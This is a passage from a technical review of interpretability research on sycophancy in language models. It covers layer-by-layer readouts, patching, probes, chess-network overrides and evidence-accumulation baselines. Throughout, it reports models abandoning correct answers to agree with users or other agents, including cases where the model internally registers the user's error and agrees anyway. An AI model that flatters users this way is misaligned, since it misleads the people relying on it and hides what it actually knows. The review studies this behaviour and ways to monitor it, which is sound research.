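A user who only asks "Are you sure?" may trigger a different process. The overlap in the top ten heads fell to four, and several of the newly important heads encoded the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. This is plausible because the user hasn't named another answer for them to promote, but a head can encode an answer for other reasons. Measuring whether the heads' outputs lower the correct letter's logit would help test the inference. This kind of pushback could well produce overtaken answers, but the paper reports no layer-by-layer trajectory for it, and Gemma changed its answer on only 0.8% of the questions.

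### Pressure from several agents

Language models increasingly receive answers from other models as well as from users. In *Not Just RLHF*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given humanities questions that it normally answers correctly with high confidence, each followed by arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. By the layer-25 measure described above, the model favoured the wrong answer on 76% of questions, compared with 44% when a single user insisted on it. When the prompt presented the same arguments as Llama's own earlier replies or as the output of a software tool, the rate reached 98%.

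Three anonymous arguments moved the model on 36% of questions, and adding one sentence saying that all three agreed raised this to 81%. Replacing one of the three named models with one that argued for the right answer cut the rate from 76% to 5%. Stating the right answer without reasons had most of the same effect. The model seems to be crudely counting the testimony in the prompt more than trying to please anyone.

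In the logit lens, the wrong answer overtook the right one at layer 17 in most of the conditions where pressure was highly effective, and as early as layer 14 when the pressure came through a tool. Patching suggests that the cause lies slightly earlier. Pressure from the three named models lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.764 on average. Copying in the neutral state recovered none of this at layers 10 to 12, 0.289 at layer 14 and 0.668 at layer 16. The recovery of about 97% from layer 18 onwards is less informative, for the same reason as in the layer-32 experiment.

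The figure for layer 16 means that only about an eighth of the damage comes from what the model reads from the arguments after that layer. Chen and colleagues found that the same model doesn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. The questions and prompts differed, but the two results suggest that several agents pre-empt the true answer much as a single user does.

Another experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that breaks a hidden state into many separate features. The researchers took the 100 features at layer 19 that had changed most under pressure and reset them to their normal values. The wrong answer lost 21.9 percentage points of probability, but the right answer gained only 3.5. The rest went to the other two wrong options. If the right answer had been a close second, it should have gained the most. The intervention may have been too crude or too late, but the result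 does not support the idea that pressure suppresses a right answer that is otherwise intact.

The paper's title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers often blame for sycophancy. Models without that training gave way at least as often as their chat-trained versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. Chen and colleagues likewise found that seven of Llama's ten main opinion heads were already among the top ten before chat training, but their average effect more than doubled afterwards. Chat training may therefore strengthen the response to a user's opinion even if it weakens the response to other models.

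### Registering an error and agreeing anyway

Pandey asks a slightly different question, which is whether a model that agrees with a mistaken user has detected the mistake. The user in these prompts states an answer and asks, "Am I correct?", so the model has to agree or disagree. Internally favouring disagreement doesn't necessarily mean favouring the true answer. For example, a model could reject Sydney as the capital of Australia without favouring Canberra.

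Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their outputs changed between correct and mistaken users, and again by how much they changed between true and false statements with no user involved. In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads. Across 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

Setting the shared heads to zero raised Gemma's agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. The heads must therefore normally help Gemma resist agreeing with mistaken users. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads instead cut agreement by 61 percentage points, so a detector can't rely on activity in such heads to mean the same thing in every model.

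The claim in the title of *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* requires evidence from prompts on which the model agreed with a mistaken user. Most of the paper's comparisons also include prompts on which the model correctly disagreed, and in Gemma those were the majority. Qwen3-8B provides a better test because it agreed with every mistaken user. A probe trained to distinguish its internal states for correct and mistaken users could also distinguish true from false statements, ranking a random false statement above a random true one 85% of the time. This is good evidence of hidden knowledge but weaker evidence of deference, because Qwen3-8B scored only 50% on the true-or-false questions and may have tended to say yes regardless of the user's view.

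Peak excess, Pandey's comparison of disagreeing and agreeing prompts, fell from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to 89% in Mistral-7B and 0% in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey suggests that the override is distinct in small models but spread over many layers in large ones. The evidence for a trend is weak because there is only one model of each size, and each comes from a different company. In Mistral, the gap peaked at layer 30 of 32, so all of the decline happened in the last two layers. The measure also doesn't show whether a model ever favoured the true answer and then switched.

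Even so, if the trend held, a detector that looks for a middle-layer lead followed by a fall might work on the small models that are easiest to study but find nothing in the large ones. A negative result would then be very weak evidence about whether a large model had given in to the user. Tests on individual heads also become less useful in larger models. Replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages changed agreement by 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Pandey attributes this to other heads performing the same function.

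Removing a single direction from the hidden state still raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Probing for the error signal may therefore be more promising in models of that size than searching for reversals. But Pandey tested how well such probes transfer only in models of up to eight billion parameters, and the best probe was less accurate than Pandey thinks a monitor would need to be.

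Such a probe would also respond to mistaken users whom the model then corrects. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's agreement with mistaken users from 39% to 3.5%, yet the overlap between the two sets of top heads hardly changed (57 of 72 before the update, 51 after). The error signal would therefore have to be compared with the reply. A reply is suspicious if the signal is strong and the model still agrees with the user.

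### Giving way while reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can change which answer it favours between sentences as well as between layers. Feng and colleagues tracked both kinds of change in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using tuned lenses trained on general text. They measured the margin between the suggested answer and the model's answer without a suggestion, though the model's own answer is not always true.

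At the first token of the reply, Qwen's final layers already favoured the user's suggestion. They favoured it less when the prompt asked for reasoning, even though the model had not yet written any. The researchers divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and measured the margin between the model's own answer and the suggestion at each division. When the model kept its own answer in a direct reply but adopted the suggestion after reasoning, the margin initially favoured its own answer and then declined. When it adopted the suggestion in a direct reply but kept its own answer after reasoning, the margin shifted towards its own answer.

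These curves move in this direction partly because the researchers sorted the cases by their final answers. The gradual change is more informative, and suggests that the first token's prediction doesn't determine the final answer. Reasoning usually helped. Qwen abandoned 8% of its correct answers to agree with a user when it reasoned first, compared with 38% when it answered directly. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8% to 17% with reasoning.

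Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences responsible for this agreement. They used school science questions to test four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained to reason before answering. A wrong suggestion alone rarely swayed these models, so the researchers placed it at the end of a longer conversation in which the user shared doubts or personal experiences.

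To measure a sentence's effect, they had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. If $\mathrm{acc}(s_{1:k})$ is the share of correct final answers when the model continues from the first $k$ sentences, the importance of sentence $k$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k) = \mathrm{acc}(s_{1:k-1}) - \mathrm{acc}(s_{1:k})$$

A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if it lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, the user's grandmother came from a village that a tsunami had destroyed, and the user suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about the edges of tectonic plates. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence it mentioned the village and leaned towards tidal waves, and the log-odds of the correct answer over the user's fell from +5.4 to −2.4. This is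 a clear reversal on a single question, but it happened across sentences of the output, not across layers.

Duszenko and colleagues describe anchors as sentences that commit the model to agreement, but this is doubtful for many of them. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model they found 1,462 anchors, and by their percentages only about 140 of the 509 responses contained any. Those responses therefore had roughly ten anchors each, in an average of about 20 sentences. Accuracy can't fall by half ten times unless it keeps recovering in between, so most of these sentences can't have committed the model irreversibly.

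Probes on the hidden states were 74 to 85% accurate at distinguishing sycophantic anchors from sentences that secured the right answer. Accuracy rose from 55–68% at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, to 73–78% by the anchor. The researchers conclude that the prompt doesn't determine the outcome. That seems right, but for three of the four models, accuracy was already at least 63% when the prompt ended, compared with 50% for chance, so the prompt probably has some influence.

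The studies compare as follows. "Pre-empted" describes the average pattern, since none of them counts reversals across layers on individual questions.

| Study | Prompt order | Readout | Overtaken or pre-empted | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Opinion, then question | Logit lens | Pre-empted | Copied last-layer state |
| *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* | Question, then hint | Logit lens, frozen probes | Probably pre-empted | Added hint vectors: 63–82% of answers flipped |
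| Chen and colleagues | Opinion added to the question or in a later turn | Logit lens, patching | Pre-empted; unclear for "Are you sure?" | Patched four heads: agreement fell from 100% to 13.5% |
| *Not Just RLHF* | Question, then other models' answers | Logit lens, frozen probes | Probably pre-empted | Copied neutral state: recovery began at layer 14 |
| Pandey | Opinion and question in one sentence | Logit lens, compared by group | Unclear | Zeroed 13 heads: agreement rose from 28% to 81% |
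| Feng and colleagues | Question, then suggestion | Tuned lens during reasoning | Shifts across the text; unclear across layers | None for the shift |
| Duszenko and colleagues | Conversation, then question and suggestion | Answer log-odds after each sentence | Overtaken across sentences in one example; layers not tested | Regenerated reasoning with and without a sentence |

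## Late layers that correct mistakes or lower a leading answer for other reasons

When the true answer leads in the middle layers but loses by the end, the later layers may have suppressed it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often leading answers lose anyway. They often lose even on prompts that contain nothing misleading, and many of the answers that lose this way are wrong.

### Tempting wrong answers

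Hu and colleagues tested 18 language models, three from each of six families, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. They compared questions that have a tempting wrong answer with similar questions that don't. In questions about the capitals of 42 countries and US states, the wrong answer was the largest city, such as Chicago for Illinois. For another 20, it was a less prominent city, such as Marseilles for France. They also compared whales, which are easily mistaken for fish, with salmon. Other tests used syllogisms with believable or unbelievable conclusions, and sentences such as "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother", where the model had to choose between "man" and "woman".

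The correct answer generally took a lasting lead in a later layer when there was a tempting alternative. The wrong answer also tended to have a larger lead before losing it, though not for the syllogisms or the carpenter sentences. On the capitals, the smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the larger city in every layer, Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital in every layer, and OLMo-2 13B switched from the larger city to the capital. Mid-sized models switched most overall, perhaps because they can reach the right answer but only in later layers. They also switched more than other models on the questions without a tempting answer, so tempting answers can't fully explain the switching.

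Both measures can be high without a late correction. If the wrong answer's lead shrinks from 3 to 1, the change-of-mind score is 2, even though the model still answers wrongly. Time to decision is also higher on any set of questions that the model often misses.

Hu and colleagues also compared the models with people, who typed their answers, chose between two options or moved a mouse towards one. Adding measures of how the prediction changed across layers often gave better estimates of people's accuracy, response times or mouse movements than the model's final output alone. Reversals may therefore partly reflect how hard a question is. The match between models and people was uneven, and for the animals it was weaker in larger models.

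### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

Deng found late corrections on questions without a well-known wrong answer. The main test used 278 pairs of prompts in which a small change, such as a negation, swapped the correct answer. The difference between the two prompts' margins would be zero at a layer where the negation had no effect. In the middle layers, the difference often had the wrong sign, and it recovered only near the output, a pattern Deng calls a wrong-dip. This pattern could not be detected from the outputs of the 17 models, which had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

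When Deng copied middle-layer states from 12 Qwen2.5 models into a neutral context, the states pushed the models towards the wrong word there too, so the dip in those models is not just an error of the logit lens. With copied states, the dip was still about 0.3 in Qwen2.5-7B but almost disappeared in Llama-3-8B (0.023, against 0.72 with the raw logit lens). Many studies of sycophancy use closely related Llama models. In those models, a middle-layer lead that appears only in the logit lens is weak evidence that the model internally favoured that answer.

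To test whether late layers correct the mistakes, Deng scaled down what the last 15% of blocks (each block is one layer's attention heads and MLP) add to the hidden state. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the original pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, but the errors were concentrated in pairs with large dips. The contrast was strongest on 200 further pairs that tested who did what to whom. Of the third with the largest dips, 29.3% flipped to the wrong answer, compared with 3.4% of the third with the smallest.

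At full strength, this test is partly circular because it amounts to reading the logit lens at 85% of the depth, which is within the range that Deng's dip measure covers. By definition, a pair that is still wrong at that depth will both flip and have a dip.

Deng's tests of model compression are more convincing. In small Qwen models, replacing the weight matrices of late MLPs with simpler approximations flipped pairs with large dips three to seven times as often as other pairs. Doing the same to middle layers, or storing all the weights less precisely, showed no such pattern. This is what we would expect if the late layers were correcting mistakes. But in larger models, pruning the middle layers also harmed pairs with large dips most, so a large dip may partly indicate that the model is generally fragile on that question.

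The size of the dip also depends on training. Instruction tuning increased it in Qwen2.5 models with at least three billion parameters and slightly reduced it in Llama-3-8B. Deng also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in two ways, and both versions reached perfect accuracy on new questions. Training on the answers alone nearly tripled the dip, while adding a penalty whenever a wrong answer led in the middle layers cut it by two thirds. Two models can give the same correct answers with very different amounts of reversal, so a detector tuned to the usual amount in one model may not work on another.

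### Wrong answers to facts the model knows

A true answer can also lose its lead when nobody has tried to mislead the model. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat for each fact in several wordings and kept the facts that it got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, it completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when asked for Barrow's professional field, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information.

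Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how often the right answer's first token ranked top at each layer. For each kind of fact, such as capitals or occupations, they found the layer before the output where this happened most often. Averaged over the kinds of fact, the token ranked top at that layer in 31% of cases when the model answered wrongly and 78% when it answered correctly. They conclude that most of the wrong answers come from failing to retrieve the fact. In a smaller group of cases, the right answer appeared at about the usual depth and later layers then lowered it.

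Since 31% is the share at a single layer, the share of wrong outputs for which the right answer led at some layer could be higher. Right answers therefore seem to be overtaken fairly often even without a misleading prompt. Some of these leads may be lucky guesses, because a default such as "English" will often be right for questions about someone's native language. Even so, 31% is higher than the share *Darkness Visible* found in ordinary text, where 61% of cases ended wrongly and the correct token had led earlier in about 13% of those (8% of all cases). The comparison is rough because that study used a different model and a tuned lens.

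The right answer can lose its lead to a token that doesn't begin a wrong answer. In a sample of about 200 wrong outputs, only about half named a wrong answer, and the rest were uncertain or irrelevant. If "mathematics" leads and then loses to "not", as in "not clear", the model has begun a different sentence rather than chosen a false answer. A lens that tracks only the first token of the right answer would count both cases as overrides.

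Identifying which parts of the network lower the right answer may help to distinguish these errors from those caused by a misleading prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that late MLPs did more than late attention heads to lower the right answer and raise the wrong output. Halawi and colleagues found that when GPT-J was given false few-shot labels, removing the late attention heads produced nearly all the improvement. The two studies used different models and tests, but the contrast makes sense because a false label can reach the answer only through attention, while a failure of recall need not involve new information from the prompt.

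Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the probability of the model's chosen token at every layer. When the answer was correct, this probability tended to rise steeply in the middle and later layers. The classifier distinguished correct from wrong outputs with up to 88% accuracy without being given the right answer. This suggests that the way the probability changes across layers can help identify a mistake even if the true answer never led.

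### Heads that suppress copying

Some components lower a leading word because it has already appeared in the prompt. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such attention head, in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small, in *Copy Suppression*. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour repeating "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps make "war" the top prediction. The researchers call this copy suppression and estimate that it accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on predictions in ordinary text.

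Copy suppression can help or harm the true answer. In a sentence where John and Mary go to the store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, the correct next word is "John". Other heads copy "John" from earlier in the sentence, and the suppression head lowers it, though not enough to change the model's top choice. Two heads that Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small also fit the description of copy suppression. They lowered the false company in "iPhone was developed by Google", which favoured the truth because the copied word was false.

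Both answers to the helium question are already in the prompt, so if helium led in the middle layers, a copy-suppression head could lower it whether or not the user had mentioned hydrogen. It is unclear how much this matters in current chat models. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in Pythia models, but their experiments don't show that such heads can reverse a choice between exam answers.

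These heads also complicate experiments that remove components. If one head adds 3 to a word's logit by copying it and another responds by subtracting 1, removing the copying head lowers the logit by only 2, because the second head then has nothing to suppress. In the John and Mary task, the researchers attribute 39% of the network's compensation for the removed heads to this effect. Removing a head that copies a user's mistaken answer could therefore understate how much that head contributes.

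### Neurons that adjust confidence

Late MLPs can also shrink a lead without favouring another answer. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied individual MLP units, or neurons, in the last layer of several models with up to seven billion parameters. Entropy neurons, as they call them, add to the hidden state in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. This makes the state larger, so the rescaling before the unembedding shrinks everything else in it. If the logits halve as a result, a margin of 2 becomes 1, and the model is less confident but the same answer still leads.

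These neurons seem to protect the model from confident mistakes. When GPT-2 small read the same 100 tokens twice, it became very confident in its predictions the second time. Preventing one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its usual level reduced the uncertainty of those predictions by up to 70%. Few-shot prompts also contain repetition, so entropy neurons could partly explain why a margin shrinks in late layers, but not why it changes from positive to negative.

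Token frequency neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues also describe, can change which answer leads. They shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in text, so the margin changes by

$$\Delta m = c\,\log\frac{f_{\text{true}}}{f_{\text{rival}}}$$

where $f$ is a token's frequency and $c$ depends on how active the neuron is. As an invented example, if the true answer is 20 times as common as its rival and $c$ is −0.5, the margin falls by about 1.5. In Pythia 410M, one of these neurons lowers common words and raises rare ones. The researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common words too often. A true answer that is also a common word could lose its lead this way, regardless of what the prompt says about it.

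### Early guesses

Many tokens that lead in the early layers are bound to be replaced later. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow the top-ranked token on passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. About 80% of these common-token guesses had changed by the last layer, as had nearly all early guesses of rare tokens.

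The logit lens gives a different result, with rare tokens mostly ranked first in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues argue that the logit lens decodes these layers badly. They retrained the tuned lens with the weight given to "the" reduced a thousandfold, and "the" was still its second most frequent guess. However, a lens trained to match the model's output does best by guessing common words whenever the hidden state contains little information, so these guesses may come from the lens more than from the model.

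Their results on tasks with a fixed set of answers are more relevant to misleading prompts. After four examples, the permitted answers usually reached the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model chose among them later. In between, Pythia-6.9B leaned towards "A" on exam questions, and on film reviews it favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. A test without a lens also supports this division into two stages. When the researchers copied an early state from a film-review prompt into an exam question, the model still answered with a letter, but copying a later state made it answer "positive" or "negative".

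This default could be mistaken for a true answer that later layers overrode. Suppose the examples carry false labels and the new review is favourable. "Positive" leads in the middle layers because it is the default, and the model finally answers "negative". The true label loses its lead, but the model may never have used the review to choose it. As with Liu's descriptions of dogs, an experimenter also needs to check the opposite case. With unfavourable reviews, the same default would give the false label the early lead.

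### Chess moves found and dropped

The strongest case that a network reaches a correct answer and then overrides it comes from chess. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, whose 15-layer transformer gives every legal move a probability. They adapted the logit lens to read the move favoured at each layer. The later layers greatly improve play, and using the last layer raised the network's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, from 1,670 to 2,268. But on some puzzles with one clearly winning move, an earlier layer chose that move and the final output did not. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate.

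With 15 layers, one of them might favour the right move by luck, so the researchers looked for signs that the network had worked out the moves that follow. A probe of the hidden states could identify the player's next move in the winning sequence with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved. The researchers also cut the single attention link that carries information about that later move. This removed the winning move's lead in 29.9% of the forgotten puzzles where it led just before the last layer and other tests showed look-ahead. Many of the leads therefore depended on looking ahead, though most survived the loss of that link.

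In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones required a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play displaced the winning move. They estimated the direction in the hidden state that made the network give more weight to limiting the opponent's threats, and pushed the state the opposite way just before the last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, while pushing in random directions recovered far fewer.

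However, recovering the right move doesn't by itself show that the push reversed an override. In the general set, the same push solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. It evidently makes the network more aggressive, which helps on puzzles where the right move is aggressive. The difference between the two rates is better evidence than the recovery rate alone, although the forgotten puzzles may also have been easier. With the push, the network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

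The chess network Leela is trained to match the choices of a search that examines many possible continuations. On the forgotten puzzles, that search gave the winning move 93.1% of its weight on average, so the network's final choice was a mistake even by the standard it was trained to meet. It is harder to show that a language model has made this kind of mistake when it copies a false label or agrees with a user, because its training may have rewarded following the prompt.

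### What to compare a reversal with

A claim of override needs a control prompt containing something similar to the misleading content but irrelevant to the answer. Marín (2026) shows why in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*. Marín attached either the right or a wrong one-word answer to a factual question and read out the layers at that word. When the word was wrong, late layers of Llama-2 13B gave it about 11.5 times the probability of the right one. Marín points out that this could be part of how the model rejects a wrong answer, or the model could be conforming to the word it was given. Attaching random words would help distinguish these explanations. For the helium question, the equivalent would be a user's remark of similar length about something else.

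The original neutral prompt can't serve as the control if the experimenter used it to choose the questions. Studies of sycophancy often keep only questions that the model answers correctly on the neutral prompt, so ordinary reversals will appear only under pressure, even if pressure didn't cause them. This risk is real, since Jiang and colleagues collected facts for which a change of wording was enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The control should therefore be a new prompt, with an irrelevant remark or different wording, that wasn't used to select the questions.

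The experimenter can then choose a middle layer $\ell$ in advance and calculate

$$E = P(\text{truth loses}\mid\text{truth led at }\ell,\text{ pressured}) - P(\text{truth loses}\mid\text{truth led at }\ell,\text{ control})$$

For example, if 40% of true answers that led at layer 20 lose under pressure and 15% lose on the control prompt, $E$ is 25 percentage points. The calculation should use only questions on which the true answer led in both runs. Otherwise, pressure might change which questions are counted, because it stops the true answer from taking the lead on some of them.

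A positive $E$ would show that the misleading content causes late reversals, but not that the later layers act against the true answer in particular. They might promote the user's suggestion over whichever answer was ahead. To test this, the experimenter can use questions on which a wrong answer leads in the middle layers and have the user suggest a different wrong answer. If pressure also raises the reversal rate for these wrong leads by 25 points, the later layers are favouring the user's suggestion whether or not the leading answer is true. A much smaller rise would be some evidence that they suppress the true answer specifically. The true and wrong leads have to be of similar size for this comparison, since a lead of 0.3 is easier to overturn than a lead of 3.

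## Evidence-accumulation models and what they say about layers

A true answer can lead at one layer and fall behind at a later one even if no group of layers suppresses it. Each layer shifts the true answer's margin over its competitor by an amount that varies across prompts, and a running total of such shifts will sometimes rise above zero and then fall below it. Psychologists use evidence-accumulation models, a detailed theory of such running totals, to explain how people make quick choices. The same theory can be used to estimate how often a reversal would happen by chance.

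### From a statistical test to a theory of decisions

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied how to choose between two hypotheses when evidence arrives piece by piece. Suppose an urn of red and blue balls is either 60% or 40% red, and someone draws one ball at a time and puts it back. Each red ball multiplies the odds that the urn is mostly red by 1.5, and each blue ball divides them by 1.5. This adds or subtracts about 0.41 on a natural logarithmic scale. Wald's rule is to keep a running total and stop as soon as it reaches a level chosen in advance. If both urns are equally likely at first and the level is odds of 19 to 1 for either urn, the observer stops when one colour is eight balls ahead.

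Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, write the total after $t$ observations as

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid d_1\ldots d_t)}{P(B\mid d_1\ldots d_t)} = \log\frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{P(d_i\mid A)}{P(d_i\mid B)}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the hypotheses, $d_i$ is the $i$-th observation and $P_0$ gives the probabilities before any evidence. The left side is a log-odds, like the margin.

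The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, treats a quick human decision as a continuous version of this test. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-conquer*, cite a count of more than 10,000 academic works that mention it in their title or abstract. The accumulated evidence $X$ changes according to

$$dX = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

where $v$ is the drift, meaning the average push per unit of time, and $s$ sets the size of the noise. $W$ is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose change over a time $t$ has mean zero and variance $t$. The person responds when $X$ reaches one of two bounds, which we can place at $a$ and $-a$. $X$ begins at a starting point that may lie closer to one bound than the other. The measured response time also includes a non-decision time for seeing the stimulus and moving the hand.

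According to Howard and colleagues, the starting point corresponds to the prior odds in Wald's test, the drift to the average evidence in each observation, and the distance between the bounds to the certainty required before stopping.

Suppose $X$ starts at zero and the upper bound stands for the right answer. The standard formulas for accuracy and mean decision time are then

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

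With a drift of 0.1 and noise of 0.5 per step, bounds at ±2 give 83% accuracy in about 13 steps. Widening the bounds to ±4 raises accuracy to 96% but takes about 37 steps, which is the model's explanation for the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Doubling the drift with the bounds still at ±2 also gives 96%, in about nine steps. Psychologists therefore associate a high drift with an easy question and wide bounds with a cautious person. With the original drift and bounds, starting at −1, halfway to the wrong bound, cuts accuracy from 83% to 57%. The non-decision time affects only the response time.

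A bias towards one answer could come from the starting point or the drift, and the choices alone often can't show which. Response times help because a shifted starting point most affects quick decisions, made before much evidence has come in, while a biased drift also affects slow ones. The parameters may also vary from trial to trial. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* explains that varying the drift between trials makes errors slower than correct responses, a pattern the basic model can't produce with a central starting point.

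Many variants drop the assumption that evidence just adds up. In the leaky competing accumulator, which Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed in 2001, each answer has its own total, which leaks away over time and inhibits the other. If the leak is stronger than the inhibition, early evidence fades and the latest evidence counts most. If the inhibition is stronger, whichever answer gets ahead first tends to stay ahead. A transformer's hidden state has no built-in leak, although the final rescaling shrinks early contributions as the hidden state grows.

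### A decision with a deadline

A transformer has no bound, so the closest experiment is one in which people must answer when a signal comes. Their choice depends on which side of zero $X$ is on at that moment, however far from zero it was earlier.

Other networks can stop early. In *LEV*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a model that runs the same layers repeatedly and reads out the answer options after each loop. In a version with 2.6 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 63.2% after one loop to 76.2% after four. A small added component can stop the looping once a score passes a threshold, which saved 15 to 24% of the computation and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The threshold is something like a bound, and because every loop uses the same weights, it makes some sense to speak of a push per step. An ordinary language model has no such threshold, and its layers each have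 different weights.

Without bounds the mathematics is simple. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) gives the distribution of $X$ at a fixed time, which is normal. For a network with $L$ layers, a starting point $x_0$ and noise $s$ per layer, the final margin has mean $x_0 + vL$ and variance $s^2L$. The share of prompts on which the true answer wins is

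$$P(\text{true}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_0+vL}{s\sqrt{L}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

### Three ways to reach the same wrong answer

Take an invented network with 32 layers and noise of 0.5 per layer, so that the final margins have a standard deviation of about 2.8. Under the neutral prompt the drift is +0.1, the mean final margin is +3.2, and the true answer wins on 87% of prompts. Now let a misleading remark lower the mean final margin by 4.8, to −1.6. The true answer then wins on only 29% of prompts. At least three kinds of pressure could do this:

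- **Shifted start.** The margin begins at −4.8 and the drift remains +0.1.
- **Reversed drift.** The margin begins at zero and every layer pushes it by −0.05 on average.
- **Late switch.** The drift is +0.1 for 20 layers and −0.3 for the last 12.

All three produce the same distribution of final margins, so no analysis of the model's answers could distinguish them. They differ at the middle layers, and the table gives the results at layer 20, calculated from the same normal distributions.

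| | Mean margin at layer 20 | True answer leads at layer 20 | Leads at layer 20, then loses | True answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +2.0 | 81% | 4% | 87% |
| Shifted start | −2.8 | 11% | 1% | 29% |
| Reversed drift | −1.0 | 33% | 11% | 29% |
| Late switch | +2.0 | 81% | 53% | 29% |

Only the late switch is an override on average. With a shifted start or a reversed drift, the mean margin is never positive, so the true answer is pre-empted on average. But with a reversed drift, the true answer still leads at layer 20 and then loses on about one prompt in nine, even though the later layers behave the same way as the earlier ones.

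The example also shows that a higher reversal rate under a pressured prompt than under a control prompt doesn't imply that the pressure acts mainly in the later layers. When the true answer leads at layer 20, it goes on to lose 35% of the time with the misleading remark, which reverses the drift, and 5% of the time with the neutral prompt. The remark causes this difference of 30 percentage points, but in this example it acts equally in all layers.

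The +3.2 is what *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* calls the firmness of the answer, and the −4.8 is what it calls the pull of the suggestion. An accumulation model lets us also ask when the pull acts.

### How often a lead appears by chance

Suppose a researcher finds a pressured prompt on which the final margin is −1.6, but the true answer led by at least 1 at some earlier layer. It looks like an override. If the margin started at zero and its drift never changed, the probability of such a lead would still be

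$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\times 1\times 2.6}{8}\right) \approx 52\%$$

where 1 is the distance up to the lead, 2.6 is the distance from there down to the final margin, and 8 is the total variance over 32 layers.

The formula follows from a reflection argument. If a random path touches +1 and ends at −1.6, reflecting the part after the first touch about the line at +1 gives a path that ends at +3.6. Every path that ends at +3.6 must have passed +1, so the two groups match one for one. Without drift, the probability that a path ending at −1.6 touched +1 is therefore the chance of ending near +3.6 divided by the chance of ending near −1.6. For a normal distribution with variance 8, that ratio is $e^{-0.65}$, or 52%. A constant drift doesn't change this result, because it affects only how likely each end point is, and the end point is already known.

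For a starting point $x_0$, a final margin $m_L$ and a lead of $b$ higher than both, the general formula is

$$P(\text{lead of at least } b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2(b-x_0)(b-m_L)}{s^2L}\right)$$

The 52% figure is for a margin that changes continuously. A researcher reads the margin only after each layer and misses brief leads in between, and a standard correction for this lowers the figure to about 39%. In the continuous case, a lead must reach about 2.75 to be large enough that chance would produce it on fewer than one such prompt in 20.

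An early lead is therefore only weak evidence for a late switch. With the late switch, about 95% of the paths that end at −1.6 pass +1 on the way, compared with about 52% with the reversed drift. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, a lead of 1 would make the late switch only about 1.8 times as likely as the reversed drift. A single prompt with a modest early lead can't settle which one occurred, but a few hundred prompts that end at −1.6 could, since 95% and 52% are easy to tell apart in a sample of that size.

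This baseline is probably accumulation models' most useful contribution to research on overrides. It replaces the assumption that margins at different layers are independent. It also gives the size of lead that should count as surprising, which depends on the noise, whereas most published thresholds do not. It uses little of the psychological theory, since the formula includes no bound or response time and doesn't require assuming that the network weighs evidence.

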